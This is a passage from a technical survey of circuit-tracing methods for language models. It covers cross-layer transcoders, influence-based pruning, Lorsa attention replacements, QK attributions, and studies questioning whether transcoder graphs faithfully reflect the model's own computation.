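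JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Suppose a model detects "Texas" in layer 3 and the MLPs of the next five layers each strengthen this information. Ordinary transcoders may represent this as a chain of six similar features, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it as one, shortening the graph.

The drawback is a much larger dictionary, because each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. The 18-layer research model that Anthropic used for testing has 17 MLP layers, so each feature needs nine vectors on average. Anthropic's dictionaries had up to 10 million features for this model and 30 million for Haiku.

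Replacing all the research model's MLPs with the largest dictionary left the most likely next token unchanged on half of the test prompts. The test excluded the easiest predictions by using only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Still, a substitute that predicts a different token half the time is an unreliable basis for explaining individual answers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, adding the dictionary's errors back as constants. Its activations and logits match the original's exactly by construction, so the match doesn't show that the two models use the same mechanisms.

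They test for that by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The responses generally match the predictions in direction and rough pattern, with some deviations.

One attraction of the May 2024 graph was its fixed weights between features. In Anthropic's dictionaries, such weights were often harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt because of interference: two features whose directions happen to overlap have a sizeable weight between them even if they are never active together. The weights did help to explain how the model adds small numbers.

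### Pruning by influence

About a hundred features are active per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Hierarchical attribution would cut every node with a negative effect on the output. Anthropic's method ranks nodes by their total influence instead, regardless of sign. It takes the absolute value of each edge $A_{s\to t}$ and divides it by the sum for all edges into the same node:

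$$\bar A_{s\to t} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'}|A_{s'\to t}|}$$

The shares along a route multiply, and adding up routes of every length gives the total influence of each node on each other node:

$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \dots = (I - \bar A)^{-1} - I$$

The algorithm keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output and then prunes the edges in a similar way. With the default settings, this typically removes nine in ten nodes but reduces the explained behaviour by only 20%.

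In the earlier example where a suppressor makes hierarchical attribution fail, $t = 3x - 2s$, $s = 2p - q$, and every activation equals 1. The influence of $x$ on the root is 60% and that of $s$ is 40%, so the suppressor $s$ ranks second instead of disappearing. The 40% divides between $p$ (27%) and $q$ (13%).

Because influence ignores signs, a feature's opposing effects don't cancel. If a feature raises the output by 3 along one route and lowers it by 2.5 along another, its influence counts both routes in full, although its net effect is only 0.5. A feature can therefore rank high because it took part in the calculation, even if it barely changed the result. Influences are also shares, so they don't add up to the logit as the leaf scores of Ge and colleagues do.

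Since the errors remain in the graph, we can measure their share of the explanation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that never passes through an error node. The completeness score is more lenient because it is calculated from each node's inputs separately, so partly explained routes still count. Suppose every route has five steps and each node gets 10% of its input from errors. Completeness is then 0.90, but the replacement score is $0.9^5$, or 0.59. Small errors at each layer can thus leave much of a deep graph unexplained.

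The results in *Cross-Layer TopK* fit this pattern. On 100 prompts, the paper compared ways of distributing a budget of 360 active features per token. Sharing the budget across layers, instead of fixing it for each layer, raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by only 0.008.

### What frozen attention leaves out

In one of Anthropic's examples, the research model completes an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". The prompt supplies the N, and the model adds "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote their own first letter in the right position, while "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which their graph can't show.

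In other cases, the missing part is the main thing to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that word.

The main graph of Ge and colleagues has the same gap, but its attention features make the gap easier to fill because they mark where information moves from one token to another. Anthropic's March 2025 graph has no attention features. Each edge between two distant layers sums every route through the heads in between, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer, a route can pass through any one head or skip the layer, which gives 13 options per layer and 28,561 routes across four layers.

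### Lorsa: a sparse replacement for attention

The Fudan team next replaced the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lorsa, which does for an attention layer what a transcoder does for an MLP. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input, using thousands of very simple heads, only a few of which are active at each token. Lorsa is meant to undo the attention superposition that the team thought it had seen in Othello-GPT.

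For each Lorsa head $h$ and token $i$, the computation runs as follows:

1. Compute attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ from query and key matrices, as in an ordinary head.
2. Reduce the residual stream at each token $j$ to a single number, $v_j^h = w_v^h \cdot x_j$.
3. Average these numbers using the attention weights, $z_i^h = \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,v_j^h$. This is the head's activation.
4. Keep the $K$ heads with the largest activations at token $i$ and add up their outputs:

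$$\hat y_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\mathrm{top}\,K} z_i^h\,w_o^h$$

A Lorsa head moves one number from one token to another, whereas an ordinary head in Pythia-160M moves 64. It reads along one direction, $w_v^h$, and writes along another, $w_o^h$, so ideally it copies only one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between Lorsa's output and the original layer's output. It uses no separate sparsity penalty because step 4 fixes the number of active heads.

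The QK circuit couldn't be made equally small. Performance dropped markedly when the team reduced its dimension, especially below that of the original heads, which suggests that the decision where to attend depends on several features at once. Full-size query and key matrices for every head would take too many parameters, so groups of heads share them. The sizes were:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
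|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of QK weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads sharing each set | 64 | 128 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Sharing QK weights reduces each head to four parameters per dimension of the residual stream, two for reading and writing and two for the head's part of the shared weights. Even so, each Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the layer it approximates. The team trained Lorsa on every layer of both models, using 800 million tokens per model.

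The sharing also weakens the claim that Lorsa separates attention into single units. All heads in a group have the same attention pattern, so an explanation of where one head attends also applies to the other 63 or 127. He et al. acknowledge that a group closely resembles an ordinary head with a sparsity constraint on what it moves. They report that heads in a group often have related but distinct functions, although some groups show no clear connection. They also report that the QK weights are more than copies of the original ones.

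For circuit tracing, the benefit is that each activation has a single attention pattern behind it. In an SAE on the attention output, one feature may collect contributions from several heads that attend to different tokens for different reasons. In Lorsa, an upstream feature $k$ at token $j$, with activation $f_{k,j}$ and direction $d_k$, contributes

$$A^h_{ij}\,f_{k,j}\,\big(w_v^h \cdot d_k\big)$$

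to head $h$ at token $i$. This is the attention formula from the February 2024 paper without the sum over heads. It is linear if one freezes the attention pattern and the choice of active heads.

### What the Lorsa heads do

One head in Pythia-160M handles repeated phrases that contain "you". It reads a feature for "you" or "your" and raises the logit of "you". Its QK circuit matches the current token, such as "thank" or "with", to a feature at an earlier "you" that indicates the same preceding word. Two of the original model's heads share this function almost equally, and both perform induction more generally.

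In Llama-3.1-8B, the team found a family of heads for arithmetic. Given "36+62=", three of them carry information about the first number to the last token:

- the number is between 27 and 43;
- its last digit is 4, 5 or 6;
- its last digit is 6, 7 or 8.

Only 36 satisfies all three. Three more heads identify 62 in the same way. The Fudan researchers had by then come to accept patching as a search tool, and He and colleagues used path patching to find the heads for specific tasks like this. They removed one Lorsa head at a time and let the effect spread only through the MLPs and the residual stream.

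To compare Lorsa with SAEs, the team had a language model explain samples of 100 heads or features from Pythia-160M and scored the explanations automatically. In 24 comparisons across the layers, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. At the 5% level used, chance alone would produce only one or two significant differences, so some of the nine are probably real. But they don't show that Lorsa is better overall, since a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur about half the time if neither method had an advantage. Matching SAEs is still a good result, because a Lorsa head also shows how the original layer could have computed its output, which an SAE feature doesn't.

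The team also estimates that about 25% of Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads. This is much broader evidence for attention superposition than the single feature in Othello-GPT, but it depends on Lorsa having found the right units. If training merged two similar functions from different original heads into one Lorsa head, the result would look like one function spread over two heads.

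*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* reports that a substantial fraction of Lorsa's parameters were dead, and attributes this partly to random initialization that ignores the limited set of directions an attention layer uses. The remedy was to assign each group of Lorsa heads to one original head, initialize their reading and writing directions within those that head uses, and initialize their QK weights as copies of that head's. This sharply reduced the dead parameters and improved reconstruction. It may also keep the learned units closer to the original heads, which would work against Lorsa's aim of finding units beyond those heads.

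### Anthropic's QK attributions

Anthropic had also tried to build a sparse replacement for attention. In an April 2025 update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, the interpretability team described the results as "always somewhat messy" and suspected that it hadn't optimised the training well. Scaling to many heads was difficult, there were many possible loss functions, and the team had no clear measure of which version was better. It turned to simpler experiments.

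In July, Kamath and colleagues kept the original attention heads and explained their scores. They split each score into pairs of features, one at each token, as the Fudan team had done in February 2024. They credit earlier users of this strategy but consider those analyses less thorough. Their main addition was to connect the explanation to the graph. For an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ in the next layer, each head gets a loading:

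$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}\,O_h V_h\,v_s\big)\,A^h(p_s, p_t)$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the features' decoder directions, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their activations, and $A^h(p_s,p_t)$ is the head's attention between their two tokens. The loadings show which heads carried the information. A researcher can then examine the pairs of features that produce those heads' attention scores.

This works because the graph has features after every layer, so an edge crosses only one attention layer, leaving 12 heads to consider instead of 28,561 routes. The features come from residual-stream dictionaries, which Anthropic chose even though they meant giving up linear attribution through the MLPs.

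In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied the name responded to the earlier "Sally" both as a name and as the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads, which attend from first names to titles like "Aunt" or "Mr." just before them, had marked it as an aunt's or uncle's name. This resembles the two-step induction circuit that Ge and colleagues traced in GPT-2, except that the heads here match a category as well as a particular word.

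The researchers confirmed that the match matters by removing the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only when computing attention scores in the relevant heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. To get this effect, they had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of all heads, or fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest. They suspect that later heads act as backups, starting to attend when earlier ones stop.

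Two further cases show what was missing from the March graphs. In the first, Haiku is asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small) and answers "grand". The old graph showed "small" features leading to "large" features, but not what made the model reverse the meaning. The new trace showed that a limited set of attention heads carry out the reversal, and that part of their attention score came from a feature for "opposite" at the final token. When the team weakened that feature, the model shifted towards repeating "petit" or giving synonyms for it.

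In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the old graph showed only that the letter B was copied from option B. The QK attributions showed that heads attend to options carrying a "correct answer" feature, and more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice. Reducing this feature on option B and adding it to A or C changed Haiku's answer.

These are selected examples, but the interventions make them stronger evidence than the two Fudan traces of the Mary and John task, which included none. Like the Fudan decomposition, the method does little to explain how tokens compete in the softmax.

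### Complete Replacement Models

On 12 February 2026, OpenMOSS introduced Complete Replacement Models in a post titled "Bridging the Attention Gap". They combine transcoders for the MLPs with Lorsa for the attention layers, so that sparse features represent both kinds of layer. The approaches differ as follows:

| | MLP | What attention moves | Why it attends there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, May 2024 | transcoder | SAE on the output of the original heads | separate analysis of scores |
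| Ameisen and colleagues, March 2025 | cross-layer transcoder | edges pass through frozen heads | not explained |
| Kamath and colleagues, July 2025 | original MLP, with gradients | residual-stream SAEs and head loadings | pairs of features behind each score |
| OpenMOSS, February 2026 | transcoder | Lorsa heads | pairs of features behind each Lorsa head's score |

When both the attention and MLP layers are replaced, only the residual stream connects neighbouring nodes. This avoids the exponential number of routes and keeps the path through the MLPs linear. No earlier design had done both while also giving each attention feature a single attention pattern.

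A "complete" replacement covers both attention and MLP layers, but its features can still miss part of the computation. Every attention layer and every MLP now adds a reconstruction error to the residual stream. Anthropic abandoned similar designs because these errors came to dominate its graphs, so the most important figure for judging a complete replacement is the share of influence that passes through error nodes.

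The team released a set of these dictionaries, Llama Scope 2, for Qwen3-1.7B, a language model from Alibaba. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users could generate graphs for this model on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Their example is a standard test of two-step reasoning, in which the model must name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas.

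The graph in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* shows Lorsa heads as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Each released Lorsa layer has about 16,000 heads, with 64 active per token. Selecting a triangle shows which earlier tokens supplied the head's activation and which features made the head attend to them.

The second list comes in two forms. The pairwise version ranks pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the attended token. The marginal version ranks single features by their total contribution across all partners. If a feature for "capital" adds 0.5 to the score with one partner, 0.4 with another and −0.2 with a third, its marginal contribution is 0.7. These totals are useful when a score consists of thousands of small pairwise contributions, but they can hide a strong pair if other pairs cancel its effect.

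Neuronpedia describes these graphs as an extension of Anthropic's circuit tracing and doesn't mention hierarchical attribution. The Fudan team also followed Anthropic's pruning method in a study of chess that April. The team may have dropped its own pruning rule for language models too, but these sources don't show whether it did.

### Chess, and a return to intervention

That study, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), applied the same two kinds of dictionary to Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays at grandmaster level even without searching through future moves. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to one thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's own MLP neurons 2.05. The raters didn't see which squares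 a Lorsa feature drew on, which probably lowered the Lorsa scores.

Lin and colleagues take their dictionaries from the linear-graph tradition but return to patching to compute the edges. They patch individual features, which are better units than whole heads. To measure how feature $i$ affects a later feature $j$, they subtract feature $i$ from the residual stream, run the rest of the network and record the relative change in $j$'s activation. The edges therefore include effects on attention patterns, which a frozen graph leaves out. However, they no longer add up to the activation they explain, and every feature needs its own run.

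In the main example, White can give checkmate in one move by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for another queen move. The checkmate depends on a white bishop on d3 that also covers h7. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from d3 to h7. Blocking their attention to d3 lowered the checkmate's probability from 28.75% to 23.35%.

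The modest drop suggests that other features carry the same information, as Lin and colleagues argue. When they subtracted twice the features' activations, the probability fell to 0.7%. This larger drop is harder to interpret because doubling the subtraction reverses the features instead of removing them.

A Lorsa feature for squares that an enemy rook defends gave a clearer result. It was active on g7 but not on h7, which is correct for this position. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the queen capturing that pawn fell to 9.32%. Features for attacking h7 with the queen also became less active, as one would expect from the feature's label.

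Lin and colleagues also asked why the network did not give such an obvious checkmate a higher probability. Removing White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of checkmate to 91.7%, and switching off the transcoder feature that detects this pawn raised it to 90.6%. They trace the effect to features that assess threats and whether the queen is protected, and conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence. Their interventions support this only in part. Directly steering the queen-protection feature raised the probability by 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 for switching off the pawn feature, so most of the pawn's effect on the decision remains unexplained.

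## 2025 and 2026: do transcoder graphs describe the model's own computation?

A transcoder graph can account for all of an output and still be wrong about how the model produced it, just as two sorting programs can return the same list without sharing any steps. Researchers call a replacement mechanistically unfaithful if it gets the right outputs by a different method than the model's.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a short note from Anthropic, Olah (2025) argues that researchers underestimated this risk when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains, so it may not help explain the computation, but it won't misdescribe it. A transcoder replaces the computation, so it can have clear features and a small error on ordinary text yet behave differently from the MLP on unusual inputs. Olah sees one limit on this divergence, since each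 transcoder has to match its layer's real output after a single nonlinear step.

### A memorized data point

Olah shows with a toy example that even one step leaves room for a different mechanism. The "model" takes the absolute value of each number in a list, which two ReLU neurons per number can do exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random sparse inputs, a transcoder learns these same neurons. Olah then makes one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear again and again in the training data. The transcoder now also learns a feature that detects $p$ as a whole and writes out the answer:

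$$y \mathrel{+}= p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

The model processes $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder has memorized something that the model hasn't. The sparsity penalty causes this because the faithful solution needs three active features on $p$, while the memorized one needs only one. How strongly these memorization features form depends on the product of the sparsity penalty and the amount of repetition. In one run, they formed when $p$ made up 5% of the data.

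Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On $p$, the feature's activation is $3 - 2 = 1$ and the output is correct. An attribution for $y_1$ would credit 1 to each of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and −2 to the bias. These credits add up to 1, but two of them are wrong, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ have no effect on $y_1$ in the model. Intervening to lower $x_1$ to 0.5 would expose the error, because the model would then output 0.5, 1 and 1, while this feature alone would give 0.5 for all three.

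This failure could occur in Ge and colleagues' GPT-2 transcoders, which also cover one layer each. The researchers trained them with a sparsity penalty on web text, where some passages recur. Their filter for very rare features would catch features that memorize rare passages, but not those that memorize common ones. The toy example doesn't show how often such features form in language models, and Olah asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

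The note also proposes a remedy based on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. At $p$, the model's Jacobian is diagonal, since each output depends only on its own input, while the memorizing feature fills in the other entries. Olah therefore adds a penalty for the difference between the two matrices:

$$\lVert J_{MLP} - J_{transcoder}\rVert_F^2$$

Calculating this in full would take a great deal of compute, but multiplying both matrices by random vectors gives an estimate with far less. In the toy example, the penalty removed the memorizing feature, though some of the other features remained slightly off. The penalty may be harder to use in a real model, because a transcoder could satisfy it with features that have large weights but are barely active. Olah also expects superposition to blur a real MLP's Jacobian, so a perfect match would not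 be desirable.

### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

The cross-layer transcoders in Anthropic's graphs have more freedom to diverge, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later MLPs. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, first posted on the forum LessWrong, argue that training rewards them for using it. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute

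$$(a \text{ XOR } b)\ \text{AND}\ (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer work out the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer combines them. The researchers then trained both types of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs.

Both transcoders reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder's second layer used the intermediate results, as the real neuron does. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features at all. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table, and four of them each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is true. A graph of this transcoder would run straight from the inputs to the answer. But cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the original network, which shows that the network does use the intermediate step.

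This happens because writing to an extra layer adds little to the training penalty once a feature is active. In Anthropic's training method, the penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors. A feature that writes equally to nine layers therefore incurs $\sqrt 9 = 3$ times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, while nine separate features with the same activation would incur nine times the penalty. If the method only limits the number of active features, writing to extra layers doesn't count toward the limit.

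Lange and colleagues found signs of the same tendency in language models. In GPT-2 Small, layer 0 of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, features in layers 0 and 1 supplied nearly all the positive contributions in cross-layer graphs, while the contributions in per-layer graphs were spread about evenly across layers.

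Per-layer and cross-layer graphs can also suggest different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma-2-2B completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence with "sell". The per-layer graph contains features for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that general grammar helps to produce the word. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which looked like pure memorization. When they steered the per-layer features in the negative direction, the model switched to "selling", and it made a similar change in a licence they had invented. This is good evidence that the model can use these directions, but weaker evidence that it normally relies on them for the MIT licence. The researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be correct here.

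This criticism doesn't apply to the 2024 GPT-2 graphs, because their per-layer features can't skip a later MLP. For the same reason, the graphs have the longer chains of similar features that Anthropic wanted to shorten.

### Tracing through the original neurons

Tracing circuits through the model's own neurons avoids the risk of an unfaithful replacement. Researchers had mostly ruled this out because neurons have mixed meanings and the circuits built from them were too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford, tests the approach on the subject-verb agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues had used. It finds that the circuits were large mostly because of a poor choice of neurons and a weak attribution method.

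The earlier comparison had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the matrix $W_{out}$. Arora and colleagues instead used the values just before that matrix, which are the MLP's neurons. Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, individual neurons are more likely than output coordinates to have their own functions. In Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though they were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

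Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the remaining gap. A circuit of about 200 neurons was then enough for nearly perfect results on two tests. The model could still do the task when everything outside the circuit was set to its average value, but not when the circuit's own neurons were set to their averages. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in this experiment.

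The comparison used SAEs, not transcoders, so it doesn't show that neurons outperform transcoder graphs. It also covered only one simple grammatical task. But the final tests ran on the original model, so they are stronger evidence about that model than a sum of leaves in a replacement model.

### How RelP compares with Approximate Direct Contribution

RelP scores a neuron $v$ by multiplying its activation by a gradient. With a single prompt, the score is

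$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = v\,\frac{\partial m_{frozen}}{\partial v}$$

where $m_{frozen}$ is the chosen output with attention weights, normalization scales and activation gates frozen. With a second prompt for comparison, the difference between the neuron's two activations takes the place of $v$.

RelP halves the gradient in MLPs like Llama's because each neuron multiplies two projections of the input, and multiplying each projection by its gradient counts the product twice. If the projections are $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, the gate is 0.88 and the neuron's activation is $0.88 \times 2 \times 3 = 5.3$. Even with the gate frozen, $g$ and $u$ each get credit of 5.3, which adds up to twice the activation. Without the halving, the credit would double at every MLP on a route.

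GPT-2 and Othello-GPT have no second projection, so in these models RelP gives the same credits through a single MLP as Approximate Direct Contribution, and it also misses the effect of inputs that switch neurons off. The Fudan team used the rule to trace from one dictionary feature to another through the unexplained neurons in between, whereas Arora and colleagues make the neurons the nodes of the graph.

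This partly answers the objection that led Ge and colleagues to transcoders, that we can't explain a frozen gate. When neurons are nodes, each gate belongs to a node whose inputs we can trace, as in a transcoder. The strength of the objection then depends on whether people can understand the neurons.

The support for frozen gates is fairly broad. Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with plain attribution patching in eight models from four families and found that RelP came closer to real patching, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The advantage is smaller when the nodes are whole heads and MLPs. On the MIB benchmark with Llama 3.1, RelP only tied with a version of attribution patching for the best average score.

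### The capital of Texas, with neurons

Arora and colleagues also repeated a case study from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied Anthropic's graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The case is a two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the trace returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that the transcoder features had formed in Haiku.

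Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

The agreement supports both methods because they use different models and different units. It is weaker evidence of readability, because the researchers chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons and knew which groups to look for. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In a separate test of connections on the agreement tasks, circuits needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

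### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons work this well, they may account for part of transcoders' success. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) tested this on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The paper calls a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron (cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7). A neuron in these models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, often for unrelated reasons, so the paper counts each sign separately.

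Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active far more often than the rest. The table gives their share of the dictionary and of all activations two thirds of the way through each model, and their share of the feature nodes in attribution graphs pruned to 25 features per token:

| Model | Dictionary | Activations | Graph nodes, first third of layers | Graph nodes, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
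| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 16% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 15% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 15% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 27% | 46% |

These features also account for nearly all the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, which Olah proposed to match. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3. It stayed the same when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the neuron features, and fell to about 0.05 when they kept only the others. No equally sparse transcoder could reach 1, but in late layers, keeping the MLP's most active neurons gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

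Retraining gives a more mixed result. A feature that reflects the model should reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. A transcoder with a fixed number of active features and a dictionary of about 262,000 features had 20,400 that reappeared, of which 12,600 were neuron features. But transcoders with learned thresholds, the type used for Gemma in the table, had about 67,000 recurring features and only 13,000 neuron features. Most of the features these transcoders learn reliably are therefore not copies of single neurons, and the study doesn't explain what they are.

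Transcoders also find concepts that no single neuron represents. The researchers looked for features that detect common word pairs such as "social security". For 75.6% of 1,500 pairs, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the pair. The same was true of almost no pairs when they used the model's neurons instead. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they were clearly harder to interpret over their full range of activations.

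None of the 13 transcoders is for GPT-2, whose MLPs have only one input projection, so the shares could be quite different there. Comparing the weights of a GPT-2 transcoder with those of the MLP would show whether they are, and doesn't require running the model. If many features turned out to be neurons, the graphs of Ge and colleagues would be more trustworthy, but there would be less reason to train a dictionary to get them.

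### What interventions support

The best defence of transcoder graphs is that many of their predictions have held in the original model, as in Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation experiments. The licence example and the agreement on the Texas circuit also support the graphs.

A case study of addition by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows that such tests are powerful but hard to interpret. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and removing them lowers accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 87 features of a transcoder for this layer that write to the same directions as these neurons, and subtracted the features' contributions from the real MLP's output. Accuracy fell to 30.6%. The features therefore capture most of what the model uses for addition, although the transcoder's training did not use the neurons identified earlier.

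Of these features, 63 closely match one of the neurons and 24 don't. Removing only the 63 lowered accuracy to 75.2%, and removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski take the 24 to be artifacts of training. But removing both groups lowered accuracy by 64 percentage points, over three times as much as removing the 63 alone. The 24 may carry backup information that matters only when the others are gone, or accuracy may drop sharply once enough of the signal is missing. Either way, the lack of effect from removing the 24 alone isn't enough to show that they are artifacts.

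### What the graph scores measure

Interventions take work for each prompt, so papers increasingly report the replacement and completeness scores, which one can compute from the graph alone. *Cross-Layer TopK* gives them for four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which differ in how they choose the active features:

| How the transcoder limits active features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
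|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Fixed number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Budget shared by layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Budget shared by layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even for the best of these, about 38% of the influence on the answer starts at or passes through an error node. Shabalin and Piotrowski report median replacement scores from 0.40 to 0.66 for nine public transcoders, on different prompts. Both studies excluded prompts where the next token had already appeared, so the figures don't cover copying, such as the repeated "WebM" that Ge and colleagues traced.

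A higher replacement score can just reflect a larger graph. The transcoder with learned thresholds has the worst reconstruction in the table but the second-best replacement score, which the researchers attribute to its having more active features. A graph containing every neuron of the original MLPs would score 1 but be unreadable. Deleting the error terms, as Ge and colleagues did, would also raise the score to 1 without explaining anything more.

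The scores measure how much of the graph runs through features, not whether the model computes its answer that way. The cross-layer transcoder in the XOR example reconstructs every output without error, so it would get the maximum on both scores even though it skips half of the computation. The scores also take the attention patterns as given, so a graph can score well without explaining why the model attended to the right token.

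Replacement scores can be higher for a replacement that matches the original model less closely. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear correction for the output. This model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model built from transcoders. Yet in their comparison of graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, the transcoders had higher replacement scores than the pruned neurons.
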